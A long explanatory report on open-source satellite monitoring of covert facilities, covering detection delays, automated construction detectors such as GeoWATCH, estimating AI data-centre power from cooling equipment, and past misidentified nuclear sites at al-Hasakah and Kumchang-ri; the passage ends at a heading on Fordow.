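Satellites usually photograph a new site within days or weeks of the first groundwork, but months can pass before anyone looks closely at the pictures. In late 2025 Iran began building an underground complex in a mountain near Behjatabad, halfway between its nuclear sites at Isfahan and Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security reported on the work on November 25, 2026, and Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, called the location previously unidentified. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*, the satellite company Vantor used archived Sentinel-2 pictures to date the first land clearing to between December 7 and 12, 2025, a range that matches the usual five days between Sentinel-2 passes. The evidence was therefore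 in a free public archive within about a week of the start, about 50 weeks before the institute's report.

Observers had many later chances to notice the site. *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi inşa*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the institute's dates for each stage. A road towards the future tunnels appeared on January 11, 2026, work on the eastern tunnel on April 3, a heap of spoil on April 28 and a second tunnel area on June 12. By November 24 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances and part of a perimeter barrier that will probably enclose about 49 square kilometres.

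### Known sites and watched sites

Analysts noticed a much smaller project at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, about two weeks after it began. Builders started an annex to a uranium enrichment plant there in mid-September 2026, and *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (Zwirko, 2026) reported it on September 29. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publicly confirmed the expansion on November 18, according to *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026).

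*Keeping up with the Kangs* (Lair, 2026) reports that the annex is only 8 to 10 m wide, or about three pixels in a 3 m image. Almost nobody would notice a change that small while searching a whole country, but North Korea specialists look at this plant repeatedly, so they know what it looked like last month. The outside of the annex was complete by late October, after about six weeks. If detection had taken as long as it did at Yumen, the public would have learned of the annex more than a year after the builders had finished.

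Analysts can know about a site for years without watching it closely. Lair writes that his group had been monitoring the Saudi missile plant at al-Duwadimi for many years. Yet about 18 months passed between the first clearing for the extension, in April 2025, and the group's report on October 23, 2026. Crews poured the concrete in autumn 2025, about a year before the report.

Neither cloud nor gaps between passes can explain that delay. At a typical 24 passes a month, Planet's Dove satellites would have passed over the plant about 430 times in those 18 months. Even if cloud had spoiled half of those passes, a high share for the Arabian desert, more than 200 clear pictures would have remained. Lair says the Saudi missile programme drew relatively little attention in 2026, even during a war in the Gulf.

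The table lists seven sites for which analysts have published both dates.

| Site | First visible work | Public identification | Detection lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex at Yongbyon, North Korea | Mid-September 2026 | September 29, 2026 | About 2 weeks | Zwirko |
| Ordos silo field, China | By mid-May 2021 | August 12, 2021 | About 3 months | Lee |
| Hami silo field, China | February or March 2021 | July 26, 2021 | 4 to 5 months | Kristensen and Korda; Bugos and Masterson |
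| Behjatabad complex, Iran | December 7–12, 2025 | November 25, 2026 | About 50 weeks | The Jerusalem Post |
| Yumen silo field, China | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 | About 15 months | Lewis and Eveleth |
| Extension at al-Duwadimi, Saudi Arabia | April 2025 | October 23, 2026 | About 18 months | Lair |
| First silo at Jilantai, China | 2016 | September 2019 | About 3 years | Federation of American Scientists |

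These lags cover only public discovery. Intelligence agencies may have found some of the sites much earlier, and American and Israeli agencies are unlikely to have overlooked Behjatabad during a war with Iran.

### The sites missing from the table

The median lag in the table is a little under a year, but that is not a good estimate of how long a new site usually goes unnoticed. The table leaves out sites that nobody has found, however long they have been there, because they have no discovery date. This survivorship bias can make an average far too short.

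Suppose a country starts ten secret plants on the same day. Analysts find five of them after an average of nine months, and the other five are still unknown five years later. A table of discovered plants would show an average lag of nine months, but the true average for all ten is at least 34 months, and that minimum rises every month the other five stay hidden.

Recent projects add to the problem because those with long lags haven't been found yet. A site begun in January 2026 and found by that December can't have a lag of more than 11 months. A table drawn up in 2030 might include several projects from 2026 with lags of three or four years.

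The table also has a smaller bias in the other direction. It probably includes too few quick finds, because analysts regularly notice new sheds and docks at watched sites, often within weeks, but seldom publish the date when work began. For unwatched sites, though, the missing cases nearly all involve long delays.

A fairer estimate would start with a random sample of places. Researchers could pick a few hundred areas of a country, go through the archived satellite images of each, and list every large site begun in the past five years. They could then check how many of the military sites had already been reported publicly, and when. This would still miss plants whose purpose nobody could recognise, but it would give some idea of how many sites the table leaves out.

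### What makes analysts look

Searching a large area by eye takes a lot of work. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, tested how much a neural network could help people search detailed images for air-defence sites. Novice analysts using the network's suggestions searched about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China in about 42 minutes. Searching by eye would have taken about 57 hours, or 81 times as long. Searching by eye at that rate, one person would need more than three and a half years to cover all of China once, and covering it every month would take more than 40 people.

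Few groups outside government have enough analysts to search everywhere, so they mostly search where they have a reason to. Analysts found the sites at Yumen, Hami and Ordos by looking for domes like those already seen at Jilantai. This method helps only with projects that resemble one already found.

Official statements and rumours can also narrow a search, especially if they name a place. Yongbyon now has two enrichment plants, and Lair and his colleagues say it helped that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, specified that the new annex was at the original one. In June 2026 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, had announced a decision to expand production of nuclear material. This gave analysts a reason to check the country's known plants but did not indicate where a new one might be. Posts on enthusiasts' forums are less reliable than official statements, though Khanna used them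 to help date submarine launches at Huludao.

Procurement notices, which CNN's reporters used in China, can reveal a site before digging starts. But a builder who wants secrecy can stop publishing them.

Wreckage usually turns up much later, after a country has built and fired the weapon. Researchers were partly lucky that wreckage in Yemen led them back to al-Duwadimi, because it came from an imported missile, not one made at the Saudi plant. Without that wreckage, the lag would probably have been longer than 18 months.

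### The SMART programme

A program that searches everywhere doesn't need to be told where to look. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set out plans for one. IARPA wrote in its draft call for proposals that analysts "struggle with the volume, variety and velocity" of satellite data, according to Nextgov's *IARPA is Investing in AI That Constantly Analyzes Worldwide Satellite Images* (2019). The programme is called Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique (SMART). BlackSky and the software company Kitware were among the main contractors, and IARPA lists the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the research organisation MITRE as the testers.

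SMART's first target was heavy construction. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, by Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, gives the testers' definition. The work must affect more than 8,000 square metres of ground in total, slightly more than a football pitch. Factories, warehouses, shopping centres, blocks of flats, schools and churches qualify. The definition excludes detached houses, solar farms, golf courses, car parks, roads and tunnels with no buildings attached, and land that crews clear and then abandon.

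The contractors' programs had to work much as they would in real use. McVicar and colleagues explain that each program received only a region and a range of dates, then had to find its own images and handle cloud and faulty data. The images came from the American Landsat satellites, Sentinel-2, Maxar's high-resolution WorldView satellites and, later, Planet.

The tests are less informative about remote places. The dataset covers about a dozen city-sized regions between 2014 and 2021 (Greenwell, 2024, *WATCH Wide Area Terrestrial Change Hypercube*). A program that does well on it has learned to recognise apartment blocks and warehouses in and around cities. It may do worse with silos in a desert. The rules for SMART's labels might also have excluded Behjatabad in its first months, when little was visible except cleared ground, a road and a tunnel mouth.

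### How GeoWATCH finds a building site

Kitware's program is called GeoWATCH, and its code is public. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a broad search at 10 m resolution followed by a closer check at 2 m.

1. Combining images. The program takes all the pictures that one type of satellite took of a region in a year and merges them into one, using the median value of each pixel. Passing clouds and lorries disappear because they occupy a pixel in only a few of the pictures.
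2. Scoring pixels. A neural network gives every 10 m pixel a score for how much it looks like construction in each merged image. It also uses 36 measurements from an older program that tracks long-term changes in the land.
3. Drawing outlines. For each pixel the program keeps the highest score from any year. It joins neighbouring pixels that score above 0.375 into a candidate site.
4. Checking size. It discards candidates smaller than 7,200 square metres, or 72 pixels, and those larger than 8 square kilometres.
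5. Estimating dates. It averages each candidate's scores year by year and drops any year below 0.3. The remaining years give a rough start and end.
6. Looking closer. For each surviving candidate, it collects all the available WorldView images and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month. A second network labels the ground as no activity, site preparation, active construction or finished.
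7. Accepting or rejecting. The program redraws the outline and rejects candidates that score below 0.3 or show no sign of preparation or building. The first image labelled as site preparation gives the start date.

Merging each year's pictures into one image makes the first step robust but slow. Because the merged image is a median, it changes only if the new ground appears in more than half of the year's usable pictures. If crews clear a field on October 1, about three-quarters of that year's pictures still show the field, so the site would first appear in the following year's merged image. An operator who waited for that year to end would find the site 15 months after the clearing, the same lag as at Yumen. Merging pictures over shorter periods would cut the delay but leave more cloud in the images.

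GeoWATCH's size limits could also make it miss small sites. The annex at Yongbyon is somewhat larger than an annex of about 840 square metres at Kangson, another North Korean enrichment plant, so GeoWATCH would probably discard it at step 4. A single dome at Yumen covers about 4,125 square metres, so the program would have found it only if crews had disturbed enough ground around it. GeoWATCH could still be very useful for finding large new factories on open land, which are far above the minimum size.

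### Precision, recall and F1

The precision of such a program is the share of its candidates that are real construction sites. Its recall is the share of all real sites that it finds. If a region has 100 real sites and the program flags 80 places, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

The SMART testers combined the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

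In that example F1 is 0.67. A perfect program scores 1, and a program that does badly on either measure gets a low score.

Crall and colleagues plot GeoWATCH's F1 scores over 18 months of development. The scores rose both in the training regions and in test regions that the evaluators had kept back, so what the network learned carried over to new places. The scores appear only as a curve, without separate figures for precision and recall. This makes it hard to tell how much checking GeoWATCH would leave for people, because a program that raises many false alarms can have the same F1 as one that raises few but misses more sites.

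Christopher Ratto, one of the Johns Hopkins testers, and colleagues returned to the dataset in 2025. They treated the problem as finding each site, identifying its stage of construction and linking the observations over time. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work.

Ramirez and colleagues want a model that can also describe a site in words, and perhaps say that a finished building is probably a data centre. They turned the SMART labels into questions and answers about 21,837 Sentinel-2 images, with another 2.3 million examples that compare two images of the same site. They then adapted a model that takes both images and text as input to train on this data. They have not published test scores yet. The images' 10 m pixels will also show little detail for telling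 one large shed from another.

*Lens* (Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2026) states that in satellite work "the bottleneck is no longer acquisition". It describes a program that lets an analyst click on one object in a satellite image and find other places that look like it. Nobody has to collect examples or train a new detector first, which the paper says can take weeks.

Lens could be useful for searches like the one at Yumen, where analysts had one example and wanted to find more. In trials on five small areas, it returned results within 10 milliseconds of each click. But in a separate test, its accuracy varied widely across eight types of land cover, with F1 scores from 0.09 to 0.80 and an average of 0.39. That test did not include construction sites. Lens compares patches that are 160 m across, so a silo dome would fill only about a sixth of one.

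### Why a good detector still leaves work

Ordinary building sites far outnumber secret plants. Goldberg and colleagues counted more than 250 heavy construction sites in an area of about 400 square kilometres near Dubai between 2014 and 2021, or about 30 a year. A large industrial country could easily start tens of thousands a year.

The table shows what four imaginary detectors would produce in a country that started 30,000 such sites in a year, ten of them secret weapons plants. The assumptions are that the secret plants are as easy to detect as the other sites and that a person needs ten minutes to look at each candidate.

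| Precision | Recall | F1 | Candidates to check | Hours of checking | Secret plants among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 16,700 | 2,800 | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.64 | 54,000 | 9,000 | 9 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 8 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 10 |

The first two detectors have the same F1 score, but the second finds nearly twice as many secret plants and creates more than three times as much work. Someone looking for secret plants would probably prefer the second, since a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a missed plant may stay hidden for years.

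Even a perfect detector of construction produces 30,000 candidates, and only one in 3,000 is a weapons plant. Better detection of building sites would therefore hardly reduce the number of candidates to check.

The first look takes about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three people at 1,700 hours each. A government or a large company could easily assign three people to one country, but many university research groups could not.

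The follow-up is harder than the first look. Suppose the checkers use the detector with 80% precision and recall, and correctly pick out seven of the eight secret plants it flags. If they also wrongly suspect 1% of the other candidates, they will have about 300 innocent sites alongside the seven real ones. Each of the 307 then needs close-up images and a search for documents. At two days per site, that would take nearly three more people a year. If the checkers wrongly suspected 10%, they would have about 3,000 sites to investigate and need around 27 people. The number of people needed depends on how easily someone can tell a weapons plant from a warehouse from the outside.

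## What can the outside of a building reveal about the work inside?

Analysts need better evidence to identify what kind of plant a new building is, or to estimate how much it will produce, than to detect its construction. Two free images at 10 m resolution, taken on different dates, can show that work has begun. To identify the plant, an analyst needs a feature that most other buildings lack, and usually an image at 50 cm resolution or finer to see it. To estimate output, the analyst needs something visible that increases with output, and a few plants with known output to test the method on.

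Earth banks help identify explosives plants, but floor area is a poor guide to how much a plant makes. Data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) are easier to measure. Nearly all the electricity their computer chips use turns into heat, which operators usually remove with outdoor cooling equipment. An analyst can therefore estimate how much power the chips use from the size of that equipment. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, does this for data centres around the world. It publishes its method and has checked some of its results against permits.

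### Recognising a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units. These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The fans sometimes look like dark holes.
- Backup generators. These are usually diesel-powered and stand in a row along the side of the building.
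- A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China it is often inside a building, but the cables still come out.

No single feature identifies a data centre. Hospitals have backup generators, cold stores have cooling fans, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation next to a data centre may serve someone else. But few other buildings need so much backup power, cooling and substation capacity together. The equipment also arrives late in construction, so for months a data centre can look like any other large shed.

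Epoch usually learns of a site from a company announcement, news story, social media post or existing database rather than from an image alone, then looks for permits. For example, it read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county and found large buildings on freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably identify data centres without some idea of where to look, because the buildings may be too generic.

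Some data centres also lack the most useful feature, obvious outdoor fans. Amazon's standard design has none, although one of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more computing power into each building.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch concentrates on cooling because it is a good indicator of how much power a data center uses. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains that the team can then relate power to computing capacity and construction cost.

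They began with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From these they worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. For a given site, they count the units and apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's maximum power divided by its IT power. Epoch normally assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others.

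An overhead image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch's model estimates that the 14 fans have a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW each. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which equals 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons a minute. The two results differ by less than 1%.

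That match supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but the building's IT power is much lower. The cooling overhead should be no more than the peak PUE of 1.2, so the formula would give at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists about 79 MW for each finished building. Some of the towers may be spares, and Epoch also used regulatory filings. If Epoch's figure is right, someone with only the image and the formula would have overestimated the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

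According to manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In others, the model gave between 77% and 118% of a separate estimate, such as one based on the number of chips. But Epoch had adjusted the model to fit these cases, so they are not an independent test. More cautiously, Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is roughly 70 to 140 MW.

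The error can be much larger if the analyst mistakes one type of cooling equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch used its model for cooling towers, which work by evaporating water, and got 1.5 GW. Epoch later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The mistake was easy to notice because 1.5 GW was unrealistically high for a building of that size, but Epoch might have missed an error that inflated the figure by only half.

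Comparing several kinds of evidence makes such mistakes easier to catch. Epoch had six sources for the power of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and estimates based on cooling and chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### Chips, opening dates and coverage

Satellite images are less useful for estimating how much computing a data centre can do with its power, because that depends on the chips. Epoch often has to infer the type from the chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

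Epoch lists 79 MW of IT power for each of the first three buildings at Omaha. But it estimates that the first has as much computing capacity as 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000. The third opened later, so Epoch assumes it has newer chips. If Google had filled it with older ones, the building could look the same from above.

Epoch usually has to infer the opening dates too. It counts the first building as operating from April 8, 2024, because the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment outside had looked finished for five months. It estimates that the third building opened on June 30, 2026, because only minor work remained in mid-May. At some sites it also uses thermal images from drones to check whether a data centre is running.

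Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch calculates this share by comparing the database's capacity with a total estimated from chip sales. According to Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), coverage was about 15% in November 2025, when the database held 13 American sites.

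The remaining capacity is not necessarily secret, because Epoch gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also notes that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing. Still, data centres often have distinctive equipment, and companies announce many of them. Epoch specialises in finding them and has located only about half of the world's capacity, so a search for plainer, unannounced buildings would probably do worse.

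### Checking claims and permits

Images are especially useful for checking specific claims. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground at Ajman, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. But the company also said the steel frame was complete at least four months before it was.

Khazna's opening date was also too optimistic. The company first said that the data centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. In April 2025, when part of the foundation was still missing, Khazna said the first phase would be complete in December 2026. An analyst could have seen from the images that the original date was unrealistic. The company also provided the planned capacity of 100 MW, in 20 halls of 5 MW each.

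According to the Federation, xAI's permits for Colossus in Memphis covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

The photographs of the 35 turbines came from a commissioned aeroplane flight, but a high-resolution satellite could have done the same job. From above, the turbines have round exhaust stacks and square air filters, whereas backup generators look like plain, pale boxes. The count was easy to compare with the number of turbines in the permit, but it did not show how many were running.

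### Assembly plants and warehouses

An assembly plant for vehicles, drones or robots has no feature as distinctive as a data centre's cooling equipment. The Federation advises that a large building at a data centre site is probably a warehouse if it has only lorries or loading areas around its edges. Many assembly plants would also fit that description, since they are wide, flat-roofed sheds where parts arrive and products leave.

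The same building can also serve very different purposes. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, so its main building reveals little about the computers inside, but its power supply reveals more. An existing substation next to the site supplied only 8 MW, and xAI needed two new ones to bring the total to 300 MW. The Federation estimated one of the new substations at about 150 MW because it looked about as big as another whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's figures supported the estimate.

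An assembly plant probably needs far less power than Colossus but more than an ordinary warehouse. The table lists power demand and other features that could help distinguish factories from warehouses, though each has ordinary explanations.

| Feature | What might suggest a factory | Other explanations | At a highly automated plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A large substation | Cold store or data centre | Still needed, perhaps larger |
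| Lorry docks | Separate areas for incoming parts and finished goods | Parcel depot | Still needed |
| Car park | Many cars, with regular shift changes | Offices or a busy depot | Much smaller |
| Test yard | A vehicle track, drone runway or engine stand | Driver training or storage | Still needed if tests take place outdoors |
| Security | Double fences and guarded gates | Valuable stock | Probably similar |
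| Rail link | Sidings for heavy or bulky goods | Many kinds of heavy industry | Probably similar |

Test yards are probably the best clue to what a plant makes, because few warehouses need a runway or an engine test stand. But a company can test small robots indoors or send finished products to a test site elsewhere. A fence or a rail siding is a much weaker clue to the product.

A highly automated plant would need a much smaller car park. If 1,000 people drive to each shift and each car needs about 25 square metres, including the lanes between spaces, the car park covers 25,000 square metres, or 250 Sentinel-2 pixels. With 50 people on each shift, it covers about 12 pixels. Analysts would also find it harder to tell when the plant had added a night shift. A small car park beside a large substation might suggest automation, but data centres often have both too.

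Combining several clues can greatly narrow a search. In the earlier example, a country has 30,000 new construction sites, ten of them secret weapons plants. If 90% of the weapons plants have double fences, but so do 5% of the other sites, searching for double fences would leave nine weapons plants and about 1,500 other sites. A second clue with the same rates would leave about eight weapons plants and 75 other sites, and a third would leave about seven and four.

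Combining clues works only if they are independent. A company may well protect valuable stock with a double fence, a guarded gate and a wide cleared strip around the site. Since all three would have the same cause, together they would be little better as evidence than one. At two suspected nuclear sites, several apparent clues pointed to the wrong answer.

### The spinning mill at al-Hasakah

In 2011, officials suspected that a textile mill near al-Hasakah, in north-eastern Syria, might have been meant for enriching uranium. They had reason to suspect Syria, since in 2007 Israel had bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Hibbs (2011), in *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria*, traces the al-Hasakah allegation to a 2006 Kuwaiti press report, never confirmed, that relatives of President Bashar al-Assad had been doing secret nuclear work there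 since 2004.

From 2009, overhead images gave the allegation new support. IAEA experts thought the site resembled the plans for a centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Libya had obtained the plans from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to several countries. According to Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011), a former UN investigator said the layout matched almost exactly. Both the site and the plans had a large building surrounded by three smaller ones, and a covered car park.

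The Associated Press (2011) reported the resemblance on November 1 and called it an "unlikely coincidence". It also said that the complex now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear production there. The likelihood of a coincidence depends on how many sites the investigators might have compared with the plans. If one large industrial site in 1,000 looked that similar by chance, a country with 3,000 such sites would have about three. Covered parking is also unsurprising in a hot country.

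Jeffrey Lewis had already begun to examine the site on his blog, Arms Control Wonk. In *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), he compared the overhead view with ground photographs, including some on a textile company's website, and concluded that they probably showed the same buildings. He allowed that Syria might have built the place for something else and converted it later.

A reader noticed that the site seemed to have no high-voltage power lines. Lewis wondered in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011) whether the cables were underground, which he said would be an excellent sign of concealment. But both a spinning mill and a centrifuge plant would need power lines, so their apparent absence was weak evidence of a secret plant.

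The German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger settled the matter by telephone, according to his account in Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011). He called companies whose logos appeared on machines in photographs of the mill, and one representative remembered installing equipment there in 2003. Krüger's inquiries led him to Jürgen Grobe, an engineer in the former East Germany, who said he had built the mill.

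Grobe had supervised the project from spring 1981 until he handed it over in April 1984. He described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles, and the three smaller buildings were stores for raw cotton, raw polyester and finished goods. The mill used two parts cotton to one part polyester, so the polyester store was smaller than the cotton store.

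Lewis found an archived Landsat image from May 1984 that already showed the factory, which supported Grobe's dates. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was in January 1984, long after construction had started, so the Syrians were very unlikely to have built the mill from his plans. The Associated Press also interviewed Grobe, and its story, *Engineer*, gives 1981 as the completion date, which is also consistent with this conclusion.

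The layouts did match, but this was misleading because spinning thread and enriching uranium can both require a large hall with smaller buildings around it. Hibbs notes that nobody had found purchases pointing to an enrichment plant in Syria. Such purchases would have been better evidence than the layout. He also describes how websites speculated in 2009 that a building in aerial photographs of Myanmar was a reactor, although the IAEA had already established that it was a machine shop.

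The IAEA's wider suspicions of Syria were correct, though a country with a secret nuclear programme can also have a large textile mill unconnected to it. After visits in August 2026, the agency reported that the former government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel storage site (ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026)).

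### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

American analysts suspected that an underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea housed a nuclear reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, so a second complex would have been a serious breach. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs from 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction. Some people thought the large amount of excavated soil meant the site could hold a reactor, and that the dams and pipeline would cool it. The military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there.

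Each observation had other possible explanations. Many underground projects produce a lot of soil and need water and electricity, and an army construction crew can build more than one kind of site. Even so, claims about the tunnels became very specific. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* records a South Korean opposition politician's claim in October 1998 that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited the dam, the electrical wiring and the presence of elite engineers as proof.

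That same month, a former American diplomat explained why tunnels were weak evidence in North Korea. Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, wrote that the country had put many factories and most military installations underground because of American bombing in the Korean War. He had seen tunnelling for a gold mine and for a hall to display gifts to the country's leader. He recommended an inspection.

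Torrey Froscher, a former CIA analyst, notes in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019) that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever agreement it signed. Froscher thinks this conviction was probably partly to blame for the agency's identification of the site in 1998. Analysts who are sure that a secret plant exists may accept weaker evidence that they have found it.

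North Korea first asked for $300 million to let inspectors in, then dropped the demand. The United States instead provided a pilot potato-growing project and food aid, which was 400,000 tons according to Froscher and 600,000 according to NTI. However, the Arms Control Association reports that Washington insisted the food aid was purely humanitarian.

Fourteen Americans visited North Korea from May 18 to 24, 1999, and spent May 20 to 22 at the site. The State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), says they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex. Nearly all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The site had the dams and the substation but no reactor.

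The team's measurements were also evidence against plans for a reactor. The report concluded that the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to a plutonium extraction plant, though North Korea could adapt the site for either with substantial changes. A State Department spokesman said construction had not reached the stage when anyone would expect to find the relevant equipment (*US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). The empty tunnels were therefore stronger evidence that no nuclear plant was operating there than that North Korea had no intention of building one.

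A second team found the tunnels still empty and unfinished in May 2000, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Satellite images could have shown whether work continued outside, but the team had to go inside to confirm that nothing had changed there.

Nuclear weapons work may have taken place nearby, at a much less conspicuous site. In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, Albright and Faragasso describe a bunker and a cleared pad about a kilometre from the tunnels. They searched the area after officials from the region told their institute that there was a test site near Kumchang-ri. Images show probable blast craters 5 to 7.8 m wide, and Albright and Faragasso think North Korea used the site to test explosives for nuclear weapons. The bunker was there by 2010. Another group had identified the same place as a missile launch site, and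 its purpose is still uncertain.

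## Can a factory be hidden underground or in existing buildings?

Putting a factory underground can hide what it makes, but the digging is hard to hide. To dig a hall 10 m high with 100,000 square metres of floor, less than a third of the area of the large buildings at the Alabuga drone plant, crews would have to remove 1 million cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up about one and a half times as much space as solid rock, so this would produce some 1.5 million cubic metres of spoil, the rock and earth dumped outside. At 15 cubic metres a load, that is 100,000 truckloads, or about one every five minutes, day and night, for a year. Piled 10 m deep, the spoil would cover 15 hectares, or 1,500 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image.

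A real factory would produce more spoil than this because it would also need access tunnels and ventilation shafts. It would probably consist of several parallel galleries, since few kinds of rock could support a roof over a single hall that wide.

### What stays on the surface

An underground factory still needs tunnel entrances and roads for lorries to reach them. At Behjatabad, the Iranian mountain site where work began in December 2025, images from November 24, 2026, also showed security checkpoints and what looked like a place to store explosives, according to Cook. Explosives storage would not reveal the tunnels' purpose, since crews blasting through rock would need explosives for any kind of tunnel.

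People and machines underground need air, which usually means shafts and fans. Electricity has to arrive by a power line or a buried cable, and the heat it produces has to be removed. Suppose a factory uses 20 MW and removes the heat with air that leaves 10°C warmer than it entered. The fans would have to move about 1,700 cubic metres of air a second. If the air left at 10 m a second, the outlets would need a total area of about 170 square metres, or about 14 pixels in a thermal image with 3.5 m resolution. A thermal satellite might well detect the outlets on a cold, clear night. Water could carry the heat away instead, but the plant would then need cooling towers or pipes to a river.

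A uranium enrichment plant gives off much less heat. A few thousand centrifuges probably use less than 1 MW, so a hall with enough of them to make material for a bomb needs only small vents and an ordinary power supply. Most of the best-documented secret sites are nuclear, so they are a poor guide to how well a country could hide a large factory, which would need more power and ventilation.

### Measuring ground movement by radar

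Radar satellites can detect whether the ground above a tunnel has sunk. The technique, radar interferometry, compares two images taken from nearly the same point in orbit. The satellite records the phase of each echo, which is how far the radio wave is through its cycle when it returns. If the ground has sunk between the two passes, the wave travels slightly further and its phase changes. Sentinel-1's waves are about 5.6 cm long and make the trip both ways, so a movement of 2.8 cm towards or away from the satellite shifts the phase by a full cycle. With a long series of images, analysts can measure movements of a few millimetres a year.

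Tunnel engineers use a simple formula to estimate how far soft ground will sink above a tunnel:

Greatest settlement = V ÷ (2.5 × i)

V is the volume of ground lost for each metre of tunnel as the soil squeezes inwards. The width of the dip at the surface depends on i, which is roughly half the tunnel's depth. If a tunnel 20 m wide and 10 m high is centred 20 m down in soft soil, and the ground lost is 1% of the tunnel's volume, V is 2 cubic metres per metre and i is 10 m. The surface then sinks by up to 8 cm, which radar could measure easily. At a depth of 100 m, with a loss of 0.1%, the surface sinks by only 1.6 mm. Hard rock such as granite would probably move even less.

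Satellite radar measurements of ground movement are most useful for finding shallow digging in soft soil and least useful for finding deep halls in mountains. Crops, snow and steep slopes can spoil the measurements. Building work can too, because the radar echoes from disturbed ground no longer match from one pass to the next, although this mismatch can reveal fresh tracks and spoil heaps. This kind of radar cannot show the layout of a tunnel or the machines in it.

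### Fordow

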